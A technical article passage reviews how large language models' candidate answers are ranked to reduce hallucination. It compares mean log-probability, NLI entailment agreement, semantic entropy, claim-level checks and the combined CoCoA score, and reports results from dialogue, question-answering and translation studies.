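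With minimum Bayes risk, the developer can also use separate pools of answers, one to choose from and one to compare against. The comparison pool should represent the model's full range of answers, so a temperature of 1 suits it, while the candidates should be good, so a lower temperature suits them. Bertsch and colleagues sampled summaries this way, with candidates at 0.5, and compared them using the BEER metric. They scored 46.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, against 43.2 for beam search. Earlier researchers had used BEER with the same data and model but chosen candidates differently, and had done worse than beam search. Word overlap is a poor measure of hallucination, but separate pools could recover some of the accuracy lost by sampling at high temperature.

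### Contradictions, degrees and clusters

Several well-known hallucination detectors use the same NLI comparisons but add them up differently, and not all of them can rank candidates.

**SelfCheckGPT-NLI** looks for contradiction instead of entailment. In the version that Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced, the NLI model takes each of N sampled passages as the premise and one sentence of the answer under test as the hypothesis. The score ignores the neutral class and uses only the logits for entailment and contradiction, z_e and z_c:

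P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The average over the samples is the sentence's hallucination score. To rank candidates, a developer could score each candidate's sentences against the other candidates, average those scores, and keep the candidate with the lowest average.

Leaving out the neutral class can change the score a lot. If an NLI model gives a pair 2% for entailment, 90% for neutral and 8% for contradiction, the formula returns 80%. Li and colleagues' implementation keeps all three classes and would return 8%. They also score a whole answer by its worst sentence.

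Contradiction-based scores can miss uncertainty because irrelevant answers rarely contradict anything. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of these conflict, so the contradiction-based score indicates low uncertainty, while the entailment-based score indicates high uncertainty. Entailment worked best overall in their experiments. When Bouchard and colleagues checked individual claims against sampled answers, plain entailment probability detected false claims better than either the absence of contradiction or a ratio that leaves out the neutral class, in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

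**The degree matrix** of Lin and colleagues gives a score that is almost the same as the agreement score. They treat each answer as a point in a network and weight the link between two answers by the average of their two entailment probabilities. An answer's confidence is its degree, the sum of its link weights, divided by the number of answers. If each answer's link to itself counts as 1, the Elvis candidates score 0.59 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.26 for C and 0.49 for D. The averaged agreement score ranks them in the same order.

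The degrees also give a single uncertainty for the whole prompt, one minus the average confidence, which is 0.53 here. Lin and colleagues define uncertainty for a question and confidence for a particular answer, so only confidence can rank candidates. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of these methods, groups the degree matrix with the directed network of Da and colleagues, which keeps the entailment probabilities for the two directions separate. However, the directed network produces only one uncertainty value for the whole set of answers, so it can't rank them.

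**Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c and computes the entropy of the result, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France assigns a probability of 50% to "Paris", 40% to "It's Paris" and 10% to "London". The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, but merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's confidence.

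Semantic entropy gives one number per prompt, so it cannot rank candidates. In the Elvis example, A and B form one cluster, and C and D each stand alone. With equal weight for each answer, the entropy is 1.04 for the whole set, which includes both true and false answers. A developer could still return an answer from the largest cluster, which amounts to a majority vote on meaning. But strict clustering ignores partial support between answers. Although A entails D almost perfectly, D counts as a separate meaning, just as the Memphis answer does.

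### The price of comparing every pair

Ranking N candidates by entailment agreement takes N(N − 1) directed comparisons, because each pair is compared in both directions. Going from 5 candidates to 20 quadruples the number of answers to generate but increases the number of comparisons nineteenfold, from 20 to 380.

For short answers, the extra computation may still be modest. Kuhn and colleagues report that one comparison took less time than generating a single token with their main language model. Clustering can also skip many pairs, since a new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing cluster. An agreement score can't skip any, because it needs the graded probability for every pair.

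Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, remove the NLI model. They turn each answer, together with its question, into a vector and group nearby vectors. Each group has a representative answer that a developer can inspect, whereas an NLI model's output comes with no explanation. They report results competitive with NLI clustering on five question sets, using older models of about 7 billion parameters. But they chose the settings that control the grouping separately for each model and dataset, by how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. That requires labelled answers, which aren't needed to use an off-the-shelf NLI model. Distances between vectors are also the same in both directions, so they can't show that a detailed answer implies a vague one but not the reverse.

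Oh and Lee's summary tokens added at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate the answers. Putting all ten candidates into a new prompt and asking the language model to pick the most consistent one added between 7% and 18%.

Comparing samples during training, rather than for each prompt, can move the extra computation to an earlier stage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, reward a model during training for outputs that resemble its other samples, so that it later needs only one answer per prompt. In translation and summarisation, this method often matched or beat selection from several samples. However, the experiments measured quality mainly by similarity to reference texts, and the method requires retraining, which ranking does not.

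### When the NLI model is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand and found that their two-way entailment test correctly classified whether the answers meant the same thing for 92.7% of pairs on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. At 92.7% accuracy, the test would misclassify one or two of the 19 pairings for each candidate in a pool of 20. Scattered errors have little effect on a candidate's summed score, but a true answer can lose support in every comparison if the NLI model consistently mishandles the form it is written in.

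Entailment reduces the effect of wording but does not remove it. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct accounts of what happens when ice is heated fail the two-way test because they present the information differently. Da and colleagues describe a question about how many students became heroes, to which one answer is "Three students became heroes" and another lists three names. Both answers fit the facts, but the NLI model detects almost no entailment between them.

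Other ways of comparing meaning make mistakes too. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of answers with a person's, using an index on which 1 means a perfect match. Where the answers had more than one meaning, an NLI model and a large language model both scored 0.84, and a vector-based method scored 0.87. Replacing the NLI model with a much larger one may therefore help little with short answers.

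Ranking by agreement also requires varied samples. At a temperature of zero, the answers are nearly identical, so every candidate gets close to the maximum score whether it is true or false.

### Answers with many claims

Entailment between whole answers becomes less useful as answers get longer, because one answer entails another only if it supports every claim the other makes. Suppose each claim in a biography has an 80% chance of appearing in another sample, independently of the rest. The other sample then supports all ten claims of a short biography 11% of the time, and all 25 claims of a longer one less than 1% of the time. Every candidate's score falls towards zero, even though other samples support most of its claims.

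NLI models also accept only a limited amount of text. Li and colleagues cut the input at 512 tokens, so evidence near the end of a long sample may be left out. *LUQ* (2024), which introduced a family of scores for long texts, checks one sentence of an answer at a time. One variant also splits the other samples into sentences and uses only the sentence that best supports the one being checked.

The usual reply is to go further and check separate claims. Bouchard and colleagues have a language model split the answer into short factual claims. An NLI model then takes each of the m sampled answers as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and the average gives the claim's score:

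c(claim) = (1/m) Σ_j P(sample j entails claim)

The answer's score is the average support for its claims. A biography whose 25 claims each have 80% support now scores 0.8 instead of nearly zero.

Bouchard and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts for biographies, with ten extra samples for each. A language model graded every claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and the share of its claims that were correct:

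| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, claim by claim | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| No contradiction between whole answers | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 | – |

Claim-by-claim entailment did best of these four methods for every model, and probability was almost useless for the two Gemini models. These correlations compare biographies of different people, so they may partly reflect which people the models knew well. The advantage was less stable on a second set of 400 questions about science and geography, where the best methods changed and each model's strongest correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.62.

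The method of combining claim scores also matters. Scoring each answer by its least certain claim lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, so one doubtful claim is a poor guide to the rest of an answer. Averaging, however, can hide one serious invention among 24 safe claims. It also favours a candidate that makes only a few safe claims over one that adds useful detail.

Splitting answers into claims makes ranking take more computation. With 25 claims per answer, checking one candidate against nine others takes 225 comparisons, and ranking all ten takes 2,250, in addition to the calls that extract the claims. Unlike scores for whole answers, claim scores let a system delete the weakly supported claims and have a language model rewrite what is left. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims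 rose from 72% to about 90%.

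## The case for combining the two scores

Wording can distort mean log-probability, while a small sample or a faulty comparison model can distort an agreement score. If these faults are largely independent, a candidate that scores high on both should be safer than one with a single high score. Combining the scores doesn't help when the model has firmly learned a wrong fact, because the wrong answer then scores high on both.

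### Uncertainty times disagreement

CoCoA, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, is the family of combined scores that Vashurin and colleagues introduced. It multiplies the model's uncertainty about an answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to other samples:

CoCoA(y) = u(y) × (1/M) Σ_j (1 − s(y, y_j))

Here u(y) is computed from the token probabilities, M is the number of other samples, and s is a similarity between 0 and 1. When u is the negative of the mean log-probability, lower is better for both factors, and a system that ranks by CoCoA returns the candidate with the lowest product. Another version of CoCoA uses the total log-probability instead of the mean.

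Minimum Bayes risk supports ranking by total log-probability and by average dissimilarity, but it doesn't require multiplying the two scores. Vashurin and colleagues justify the product by testing alternatives.

For the four answers about Elvis Presley, the average of the two directions of entailment can serve as the similarity:

| Candidate | Negative mean log-probability | Average dissimilarity | Product |
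|---|---|---|---|
| A: "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" | 0.50 | 0.545 | **0.27** |
| B: "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo" | 0.90 | 0.587 | 0.53 |
| C: "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" | 0.30 | 0.985 | 0.30 |
| D: "Elvis came into the world in Mississippi" | 1.20 | 0.687 | 0.82 |

The combined score ranks A above the false answer C, but only narrowly. C would have won if its mean log-probability had been −0.27 instead of −0.30. In this example, combining the scores corrects the mistake that log-probability alone produces, but it separates the two answers far less clearly than agreement alone does.

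Log-probability is more useful when agreement scores tie, as they do for two contradictory answers, because it then decides the order.

### Why multiply

Vashurin and colleagues found that adding the two parts worked less well overall than multiplying them, and they argue that a sum underemphasises the interaction between the parts. A simpler explanation is that the parts differ in scale. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, while a long answer's total log-probability can be −50 or lower, so the log-probability makes up almost all of the sum. Multiplication avoids this problem because rescaling u by a constant doesn't change the order of the products.

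Addition and multiplication return different Elvis answers when u is the total log-probability. The sums are 4.5 for A and 3.4 for C, so addition returns Memphis. The products are 2.2 for A and 2.4 for C, so multiplication still returns Tupelo.

The experiments fit this explanation. Vashurin and colleagues measured how well each version identified poor answers on seven datasets with three models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With total log-probability, the sum averaged 0.415 across the 21 combinations and the product averaged 0.471. With mean log-probability, which stays closer in size to the dissimilarity, the sum averaged 0.461 and the product 0.462. A developer who already divides by length gains almost nothing by multiplying the scores instead of adding them.

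The product also has a weakness, because one very low factor can cancel a high one. If C's mean log-probability were −0.05, its product would be about 0.05 and it would win easily, even though no other sample supported it. So CoCoA doesn't require a candidate to do well on both scores. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest the more cautious rule of taking the larger of the two uncertainties, which gives A 0.545 and C 0.985. This rule needs both uncertainties on a common scale, but the negated mean log-probability has no upper limit.

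Another variant replaced each answer's own dissimilarity with the average over all pairs of samples. It did somewhat worse at identifying poor answers. It would also add nothing to log-probability for ranking, because it would multiply the uncertainty of every candidate for a prompt by the same number and leave their order unchanged.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA by rejection. They took one answer to each prompt, discarded the least confident answers first, and tracked the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, summarises the result:

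PRR = (AUC_score − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

Each AUC is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of answers discarded. A PRR of 1 means ranking by the score discards answers in the ideal order, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative value means it does worse than random.

Suppose five of ten answers are correct. Discarding five at random leaves accuracy at 50% on average, while discarding the five wrong ones raises it to 100%. If using a score to choose which five to discard removes four wrong answers and one correct one, accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 30 points out of a possible 50. PRR makes this comparison across a range of rejection rates, which Vashurin and colleagues capped at 50%.

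Unlike AUROC, PRR can use graded measures of quality without a cut-off between right and wrong. But it too measures detection, not within-prompt ranking.

### CoCoA's results

The experiments used the same Llama 3.1, Mistral and Falcon 3 models as the selection results given earlier. The table shows PRR for Llama's greedy answers, with similarity measured against answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

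| Test | Mean log-probability | Similarity to the samples | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.25 | **0.38** | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.51 | **0.61** | 0.59 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | **0.46** | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.30 | 0.37 | **0.43** |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.37 | 0.02 | **0.39** |
| French to English | 0.35 | 0.39 | **0.45** |
| German to English | 0.42 | 0.45 | **0.51** |

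CoCoA came first on four tests and second on the other three. Similarity alone did better on trivia and on questions about a passage, the two tests closest to ordinary factual questions. The main reason to use the combination is that it never did badly, which helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which signal suits a task. Even on the news summaries, where similarity was almost worthless, multiplying by it did no harm.

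On MMLU, CoCoA did slightly worse than mean log-probability for all three models, and for the larger Gemma 3 12B as well. This may be because an exam answer is a single letter, which the model can't phrase in several ways, so there are no differences in wording for the similarity score to correct for.

The AUROC figures, with GPT-4o grading Llama's greedy answers, follow the same pattern. Compared with mean log-probability, CoCoA raised AUROC from 64.0% to 69.9% on CoQA, from 81.5% to 84.8% on TriviaQA and from 66.1% to 74.5% on GSM8K. On MMLU it lowered AUROC from 77.8% to 77.0%.

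Vashurin and colleagues also scored the most probable of several samples instead of the greedy answer. Averaged over the four question-answering tests, Llama's PRR was 0.532 for mean log-probability, 0.422 for the degree matrix and 0.571 for CoCoA. Comparing CoCoA with the degree matrix exaggerates the benefit of adding probabilities, because the degree matrix in this test gives one uncertainty for the whole prompt. The scored answer's similarity to the other samples reached a PRR of 0.535, so adding log-probability to it raised PRR by only 0.036.

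Much of that gain depends on the maths problems in GSM8K, where both mean log-probability and CoCoA had a PRR above 0.9, far higher than on any other test. Without GSM8K, the averages over the remaining three tests are 0.406 for mean log-probability, 0.449 for similarity and 0.453 for CoCoA. The high maths figures also depend on the grader. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead of the automatic accuracy measure, mean log-probability's PRR on GSM8K fell from 0.911 to 0.185 and CoCoA's from 0.924 to 0.199. With GPT-4o as grader, CoCoA still had a higher average across the four tests than mean log-probability, 0.389 compared with 0.345.

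### Similarity is not entailment

The main experiments measured similarity with a cross-encoder rather than an NLI model. A cross-encoder reads two texts together and rates how alike their meanings are. Like a distance between vectors, this rating has no direction, so it doesn't show which text entails the other. The cross-encoder may also rate two sentences as fairly similar when they differ only in a name.

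That could change the ranking when scores are close. C ranks below A partly because its average similarity to the other answers is only 0.015. A cross-encoder might raise that to 0.10 because "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" has the same form as A. If it did, and A's score stayed the same, C would rank above A.

Vashurin and colleagues also ran CoCoA with an NLI model. For greedy answers, this version did slightly better than the cross-encoder version on CoQA and TriviaQA with all three models. With Llama, for example, PRR on TriviaQA was 0.600 against 0.593. But the NLI version did much worse on translation, with 0.354 against 0.444 from French and 0.438 against 0.514 from German. They recommend choosing the similarity function to suit the task. So replacing the cross-encoder with entailment should do little harm for short factual answers.

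### Later tests show smaller gains

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA independently, using total log-probability as the uncertainty score, an NLI model as the similarity function, and ten samples per question from Llama 3.2 3B. CoCoA and total log-probability alone tied on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 84.1%. CoCoA scored higher on yes-or-no questions (68.7% against 67.3%) and on questions about a passage (84.4% against 83.6%), but these gaps are too small to mean much with 500 questions or fewer. On maths, CoCoA scored lower (78.6% against 83.8%).

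They recommend probability when ranking the answers correctly matters most, and CoCoA when a system needs a confidence figure that matches the actual rate of correct answers. Flagging doubtful answers with CoCoA was still much better than using no score. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 60.8% overall and 87.1% among the 264 of 500 answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8.

Three of CoCoA's developers, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov, included larger models in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). They tested 16 scores on five models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They had GPT-5 grade the answers and calculated the PRR over rejection rates up to 75%.

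On the questions with a single correct answer, PRR averaged 0.556 for mean log-probability, 0.511 for similarity to the samples and 0.580 for CoCoA. Asking the model how confident it was did better, at 0.611. Semantic density, another method that combines probability with meaning, scored highest, at 0.644. This is stronger evidence for combining the signals than for CoCoA's formula.

All of these scores did worse when a question had several acceptable answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. CoCoA fell to 0.393 and mean log-probability to 0.372. When a model can produce many correct answers, it spreads its probability over them, so its samples can disagree even when all of them are correct. This could also mislead a ranking. Suppose a prompt asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and eight samples name six different desert animals once each and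 a penguin twice. Ranking by agreement would favour the penguin, and CoCoA would avoid it only if the model gave the word a low enough probability.

### CoCoA Light

CoCoA needs extra samples for every prompt, even when the system shows only the greedy answer. CoCoA Light instead uses a small neural network with one hidden layer to estimate the dissimilarity that sampling would have found. The network's input is the activations from a middle layer of the language model, averaged over the text. The system multiplies the estimate by the uncertainty from the token probabilities, as in CoCoA.

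Vashurin and colleagues trained the network on 1,461 to 10,000 examples per dataset. The network learns from the model's own samples, so the examples don't need correctness labels. However, the developer has to train a new network for each model and needs access to the model's activations, which services that return only text don't provide.

On average, CoCoA Light performed nearly as well as full CoCoA. For Gemma 3 12B's greedy answers, the average PRR across the seven tests was 0.428 for mean log-probability, 0.480 for CoCoA Light and 0.493 for full CoCoA. The difference between the two versions was larger on maths, where CoCoA Light scored 0.353 and full CoCoA 0.439. With Falcon 3, they did equally well on average.

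CoCoA Light saves less computation when the task is to rank candidates. The developer has to sample those candidates anyway, so predicting their disagreement only removes the need to compare them with each other. The predictions also may not distinguish the candidates well. A network can get a good PRR by identifying difficult questions, and it would then predict similar disagreement for every answer to the same question.

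### Choosing an answer with a combined score

Vashurin and colleagues used CoCoA to score greedy answers, the most probable samples and the samples most similar to the rest, but not to choose which answer to return. Evidence on choosing answers comes from other methods that combine the signals, such as confidence-weighted voting and tuned ensembles.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, turn each candidate's final answer into a vector, average the vectors, and return the candidate whose vector is closest to the average. In one version, all candidates count equally, which makes it a pure agreement score. In another, each vector's weight is proportional to the probability the model gave the whole response.

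Here, unlike in CoCoA, probability determines how much influence a candidate has on the consensus, so one very probable answer can pull the average towards itself. In the Elvis example, the Memphis answer would receive 82% of the total weight, and the method would return it. CoCoA, using the same total probabilities, returns Tupelo.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these rules on science questions, arithmetic, maths problems and formal logic. The table gives average accuracy over five tests for two small models:

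| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no sampling | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| Highest mean log-probability | 31.8% | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Closest to the unweighted average | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| Closest to the probability-weighted average | 55.9% | 60.2% |

Adding probability to the consensus lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for Qwen and raised it by 3.5 points for Llama. Most of Llama's improvement came from the formal logic questions, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 33.1%. Greedy decoding had scored 34.9% on those questions, so the probabilities mostly recovered accuracy there that sampling and consensus had lost.

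## The direct comparison on passage-grounded dialogue

Wan and colleagues compared mean log-probability and entailment agreement as ways to choose among several replies that the same model had written for the same prompt. Their study, posted in 2023 and revised in 2024, appears to be the only direct test of the two as ways to reduce hallucination. Log-probability did better in almost every comparison when the models sampled their replies, but agreement did slightly better when the replies came from beam search.

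### Four models and 36 settings

The task was knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a model receives a passage and the latest turn of a conversation and has to reply using the passage. A reply counts as hallucinated if the passage doesn't support it.

Wan and colleagues trained four models for this task on 36,809 turns from FaithDial, a collection of conversations that stay close to their source passages. The models were GPT2-small, T5-base, GPT2-medium and OpenLlama-3B, which range from 117 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on other FaithDial conversations and on two collections not used for training, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

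Each model produced five candidates per prompt with each of three decoding methods. Top-k sampling kept the 50 most probable tokens, nucleus sampling combined that limit with a threshold of p = 0.9, and both used a temperature of 1. Beam search kept five partial replies at each step. With four models and three datasets, this made 36 settings.

An off-the-shelf NLI model built on the language model RoBERTa-large computed the entailment probabilities. FaithCritic, another classifier built on RoBERTa-large, graded each chosen reply as faithful or hallucinated.

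The baseline was a single reply with no ranking. For the two sampling methods, that reply is a random sample, which is usually easier to beat than a greedy answer. Wan and colleagues did not test greedy decoding.

### Weak correlations that still help

Before ranking anything, Wan and colleagues measured how each score correlated with hallucination across nucleus samples on FaithDial. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in hallucination that the score accounts for:

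| Model | Log-probability: correlation | Variation explained | Agreement: correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | −0.265 | 7.0% | −0.165 | 2.7% |
| GPT2-medium | −0.231 | 5.3% | −0.146 | 2.1% |
| T5-base | −0.205 | 4.2% | −0.067 | 0.4% |
| OpenLlama-3B | −0.173 | 3.0% | −0.110 | 1.2% |

All eight correlations are negative, so more confident replies tended to contain fewer hallucinations. Log-probability had the stronger correlation for every model. The p-values are tiny, but with thousands of replies even a very weak correlation is statistically significant. The correlations also mix replies to different prompts, so they partly measure how well each score detects difficult prompts.

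Explaining 7% of the variation sounds too little to be useful, but correlations with rare events tend to be small. If a fraction f of replies are hallucinated, the correlation r depends on d, the gap between the average scores of faithful and hallucinated replies, measured in standard deviations:

r² = d² / (d² + 1/(f(1 − f)))

GPT2-small hallucinated in 8.8% of its nucleus samples. If we treat the grader's verdict as yes or no, the model's correlations imply that the mean scores of faithful and hallucinated replies differ by 0.97 standard deviations for log-probability and 0.59 for agreement. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a random faithful reply would outscore a random hallucinated one about 75% of the time by log-probability and 66% of the time by agreement. OpenLlama-3B has a lower correlation for log-probability mainly because it hallucinated less often,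 in 4.3% of replies, but the difference in mean scores is still 0.87 standard deviations.

### Log-probability leads among sampled replies

With nucleus sampling, 91.2% of GPT2-small's unranked replies on FaithDial were faithful. Ranking by log-probability raised this to 97.6%, and ranking by entailment agreement raised it to 95.7%. On CMU-DoG, the faithful share rose from 38.3% to 50.0% with log-probability but only to 40.8% with agreement. Both gains were small on TopicalChat, where the share rose from 14.6% to 16.7% with log-probability and 15.1% with agreement.

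The other models gave similar results. Log-probability did better than agreement in 23 of the 24 settings that used sampling. The exception was T5-base with nucleus sampling on TopicalChat, where agreement reached 27.9% and log-probability only 23.8%, below the unranked 26.4%.

The table averages the percentages of faithful replies over the four models, and the sampling rows also average the two sampling methods:

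| Candidates | Dataset | No ranking | Log-probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | FaithDial | 88.6% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Sampled | CMU-DoG | 40.1% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Sampled | TopicalChat | 19.3% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| Beam search | FaithDial | 76.3% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Beam search | CMU-DoG | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Beam search | TopicalChat | 17.8% | 17.1% | 18.0% |

With sampled candidates, ranking by log-probability improved faithfulness by two to three times as much as ranking by agreement.

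Wan and colleagues did not test why log-probability did so well, but the passage may be part of the reason. The model computes each token's probability with the passage in its context, so a reply that uses the passage's names and phrases should score highly. An agreement score compares the replies with one another and not with the passage, so an unsupported claim that appears in three of five replies raises the scores of those three.

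The gains on TopicalChat may be small because the candidates often included no faithful reply, or because the scores failed to pick out the faithful ones. If each of GPT2-small's nucleus samples had an independent 14.6% chance of being faithful, five samples would include a faithful one 55% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because replies to the harder prompts tend to fail together. Wan and colleagues do not report how often at least one candidate was faithful, so it isn't clear how much a better scoring method could have added.

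### Examples of the chosen replies

The Elvis Presley example used earlier resembles a real FaithDial prompt in the study, in which the passage says that Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. An unranked reply gave his birthplace as Memphis. Ranking by agreement selected "He was born in Mississippi", which is faithful but leaves out the town.

According to another passage, Guns N' Roses released six studio albums and sold more than 100 million records. In the unranked reply, the band had released over 100 million albums. Ranking by agreement selected a reply about the band selling more than 100 million records.

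In the log-probability examples, the selected replies stay closer to the passage's wording. One passage describes "Heartbreak Hotel" as Presley's first single for the record company RCA. The unranked reply called it his first single, which the passage doesn't support, while the selected reply kept the words "first RCA single". In the other example, the unranked reply told the user that they were the first modern bodybuilder in the West, while the selected reply correctly named Eugen Sandow.

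These four examples show the kinds of error that ranking can remove, but not how often it does so. The log-probability examples also raise the question of whether the grader favours copied text.

### The beam-search exception

Agreement did better than log-probability in seven of the 12 beam-search settings, worse in four, and equally well in one. In two of the four settings where log-probability did better, both scores did worse than no ranking.

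The difference between sampling and beam search became clearer as the number of candidates grew. These are the percentages of faithful replies from GPT2-small on FaithDial:

| Candidates and score | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, log-probability | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Nucleus, agreement | 95.7% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Top-k, log-probability | 95.6% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
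| Top-k, agreement | 89.9% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Beam search, log-probability | 73.9% | 73.7% | 72.9% |
| Beam search, agreement | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that a larger pool helps agreement but doesn't help log-probability much. That fits the beam-search results well, but with nucleus sampling, where both scores were already close to 100%, a larger pool roughly halved the share of hallucinated replies for both methods, from 2.4% to 1.3% for log-probability and from 4.3% to 2.3% for agreement. Agreement needed 20 nucleus samples to match log-probability with five.

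The exception probably arises because beam search already selects candidates for high probability, though the study does not test this explanation. The candidates' log-probabilities should therefore be close together and give little basis for a ranking. For example, five sampled replies might have mean log-probabilities between −0.4 and −1.1, while five beam-search replies might all fall between −0.30 and −0.34. Agreement can still add information because beam search does not use it to select candidates.

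A wider search can also find texts that are more probable but worse. Translation researchers call this the "beam search curse" (Müller and Sennrich, 2021, *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*). This effect would fit the slight decline in results from log-probability ranking as the number of beam-search candidates grew.

Other experiments give less support to agreement among beam-search candidates. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, used similarity between candidates to choose English-to-German translations. Increasing the pool from 20 to 40 candidates raised the COMET quality score from 71.0 to 72.2 with sampling, but the score stayed at 75.2 with beam search. They suggest that larger beam-search pools help little because the candidates lack variety. Wan and colleagues' results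 are consistent with this in relative terms, since going from five candidates to 20 removed 23% of the hallucinations that remained under agreement ranking with beam search and 47% with nucleus sampling.

In *The Highs and Lows of Simple Lexical Domain Adaptation Approaches*, Bogoychev and Chen (2021) reranked six beam-search translations by their similarity to one another, expecting a hallucinated one to stand out. They had trained the German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on other subjects. On legal text, reranking raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, from 17.8 to 19.8. This gain came from better output length rather than word choice, and METEOR, another overlap measure, fell from 0.36 to 0.31. When they split words into tokens differently, reranking lowered BLEU on legal text from 19.6 to 16.6. Neither measure counts hallucinations, but these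 results show that choosing beam-search candidates by agreement can produce worse translations.

The exception would have made little difference on FaithDial for three of Wan and colleagues' models. GPT2-small's best beam-search result was 78.1%, well below the 91.2% for a single unranked nucleus sample. T5-base's unranked beam-search replies, by contrast, were 99.3% faithful on FaithDial and 66.1% on CMU-DoG, better than any of its ranked samples. For these models, how the candidates were produced could matter more than the score used to rank them.

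### Limits of the dialogue test

Because the study measured faithfulness to a passage, its results say little about questions without one, where log-probability depends on what the model remembers.

Wan and colleagues evaluated the selected replies only with FaithCritic, and no human checked its labels. They report one percentage for each setting without an error range, so the differences of about one point on TopicalChat may be due to chance. They also did not measure whether the replies were useful, and a ranking rule could improve faithfulness by choosing replies that say very little.

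Ranking by log-probability did worse than no ranking in six of the 36 settings, five of them with beam search. Ranking by agreement did worse in three, all with beam search. All of these failures were on CMU-DoG or TopicalChat, which is a reason to test a ranking rule on the kind of prompts the system will receive.

The models were small even for 2023 and specialised for this one task. A current general-purpose model might hallucinate less often when given a passage, and its token probabilities might relate differently to its mistakes.

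The experiment also did not test the natural alternative of using an NLI model to check whether the passage entails each reply, instead of whether the replies entail one another. This takes only one comparison per candidate. Experiments on translation and summarisation have tested similar checks against the source.

### Reranking translations

A translation model's output should also be faithful to a source text, and its worst hallucinations are almost unrelated to that text. In one example from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), a model translated a German sentence about mobile phones as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

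Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that a small German-to-English model had produced with low mean log-probability. For each one, they generated ten alternatives using Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that the same model gives varied outputs. They used COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality without a human reference, to select one alternative, and had professional translators judge the results. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds.

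Guerreiro and colleagues also selected translations by mean log-probability. This improved the translations too, but it left slightly more hallucinations and fewer correct translations than COMET-QE. The result is the closest support from translation for ranking by log-probability, and it includes human judgements. However, they did not use agreement to select a translation. Some of the improvement probably came just from generating new translations, since they attribute most of the hallucinations to chance during generation.

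The same experiment shows that a good detector may not be the best ranker. Among the methods that didn't need a reference translation, mean log-probability was the best at detecting hallucinations and COMET-QE was one of the worst. Yet COMET-QE was better than mean log-probability at choosing among ten translations of the same sentence.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same model and tested more ways of comparing each candidate with the source. To measure entailment, they used a multilingual NLI model to estimate the probability that the source entailed the translation and the probability that the translation entailed the source, then multiplied the two. They also tested LaBSE, which turns sentences from different languages into vectors and measures how close they are, and ALTI, which uses the translation model's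 calculations to estimate how much the source influenced the output.

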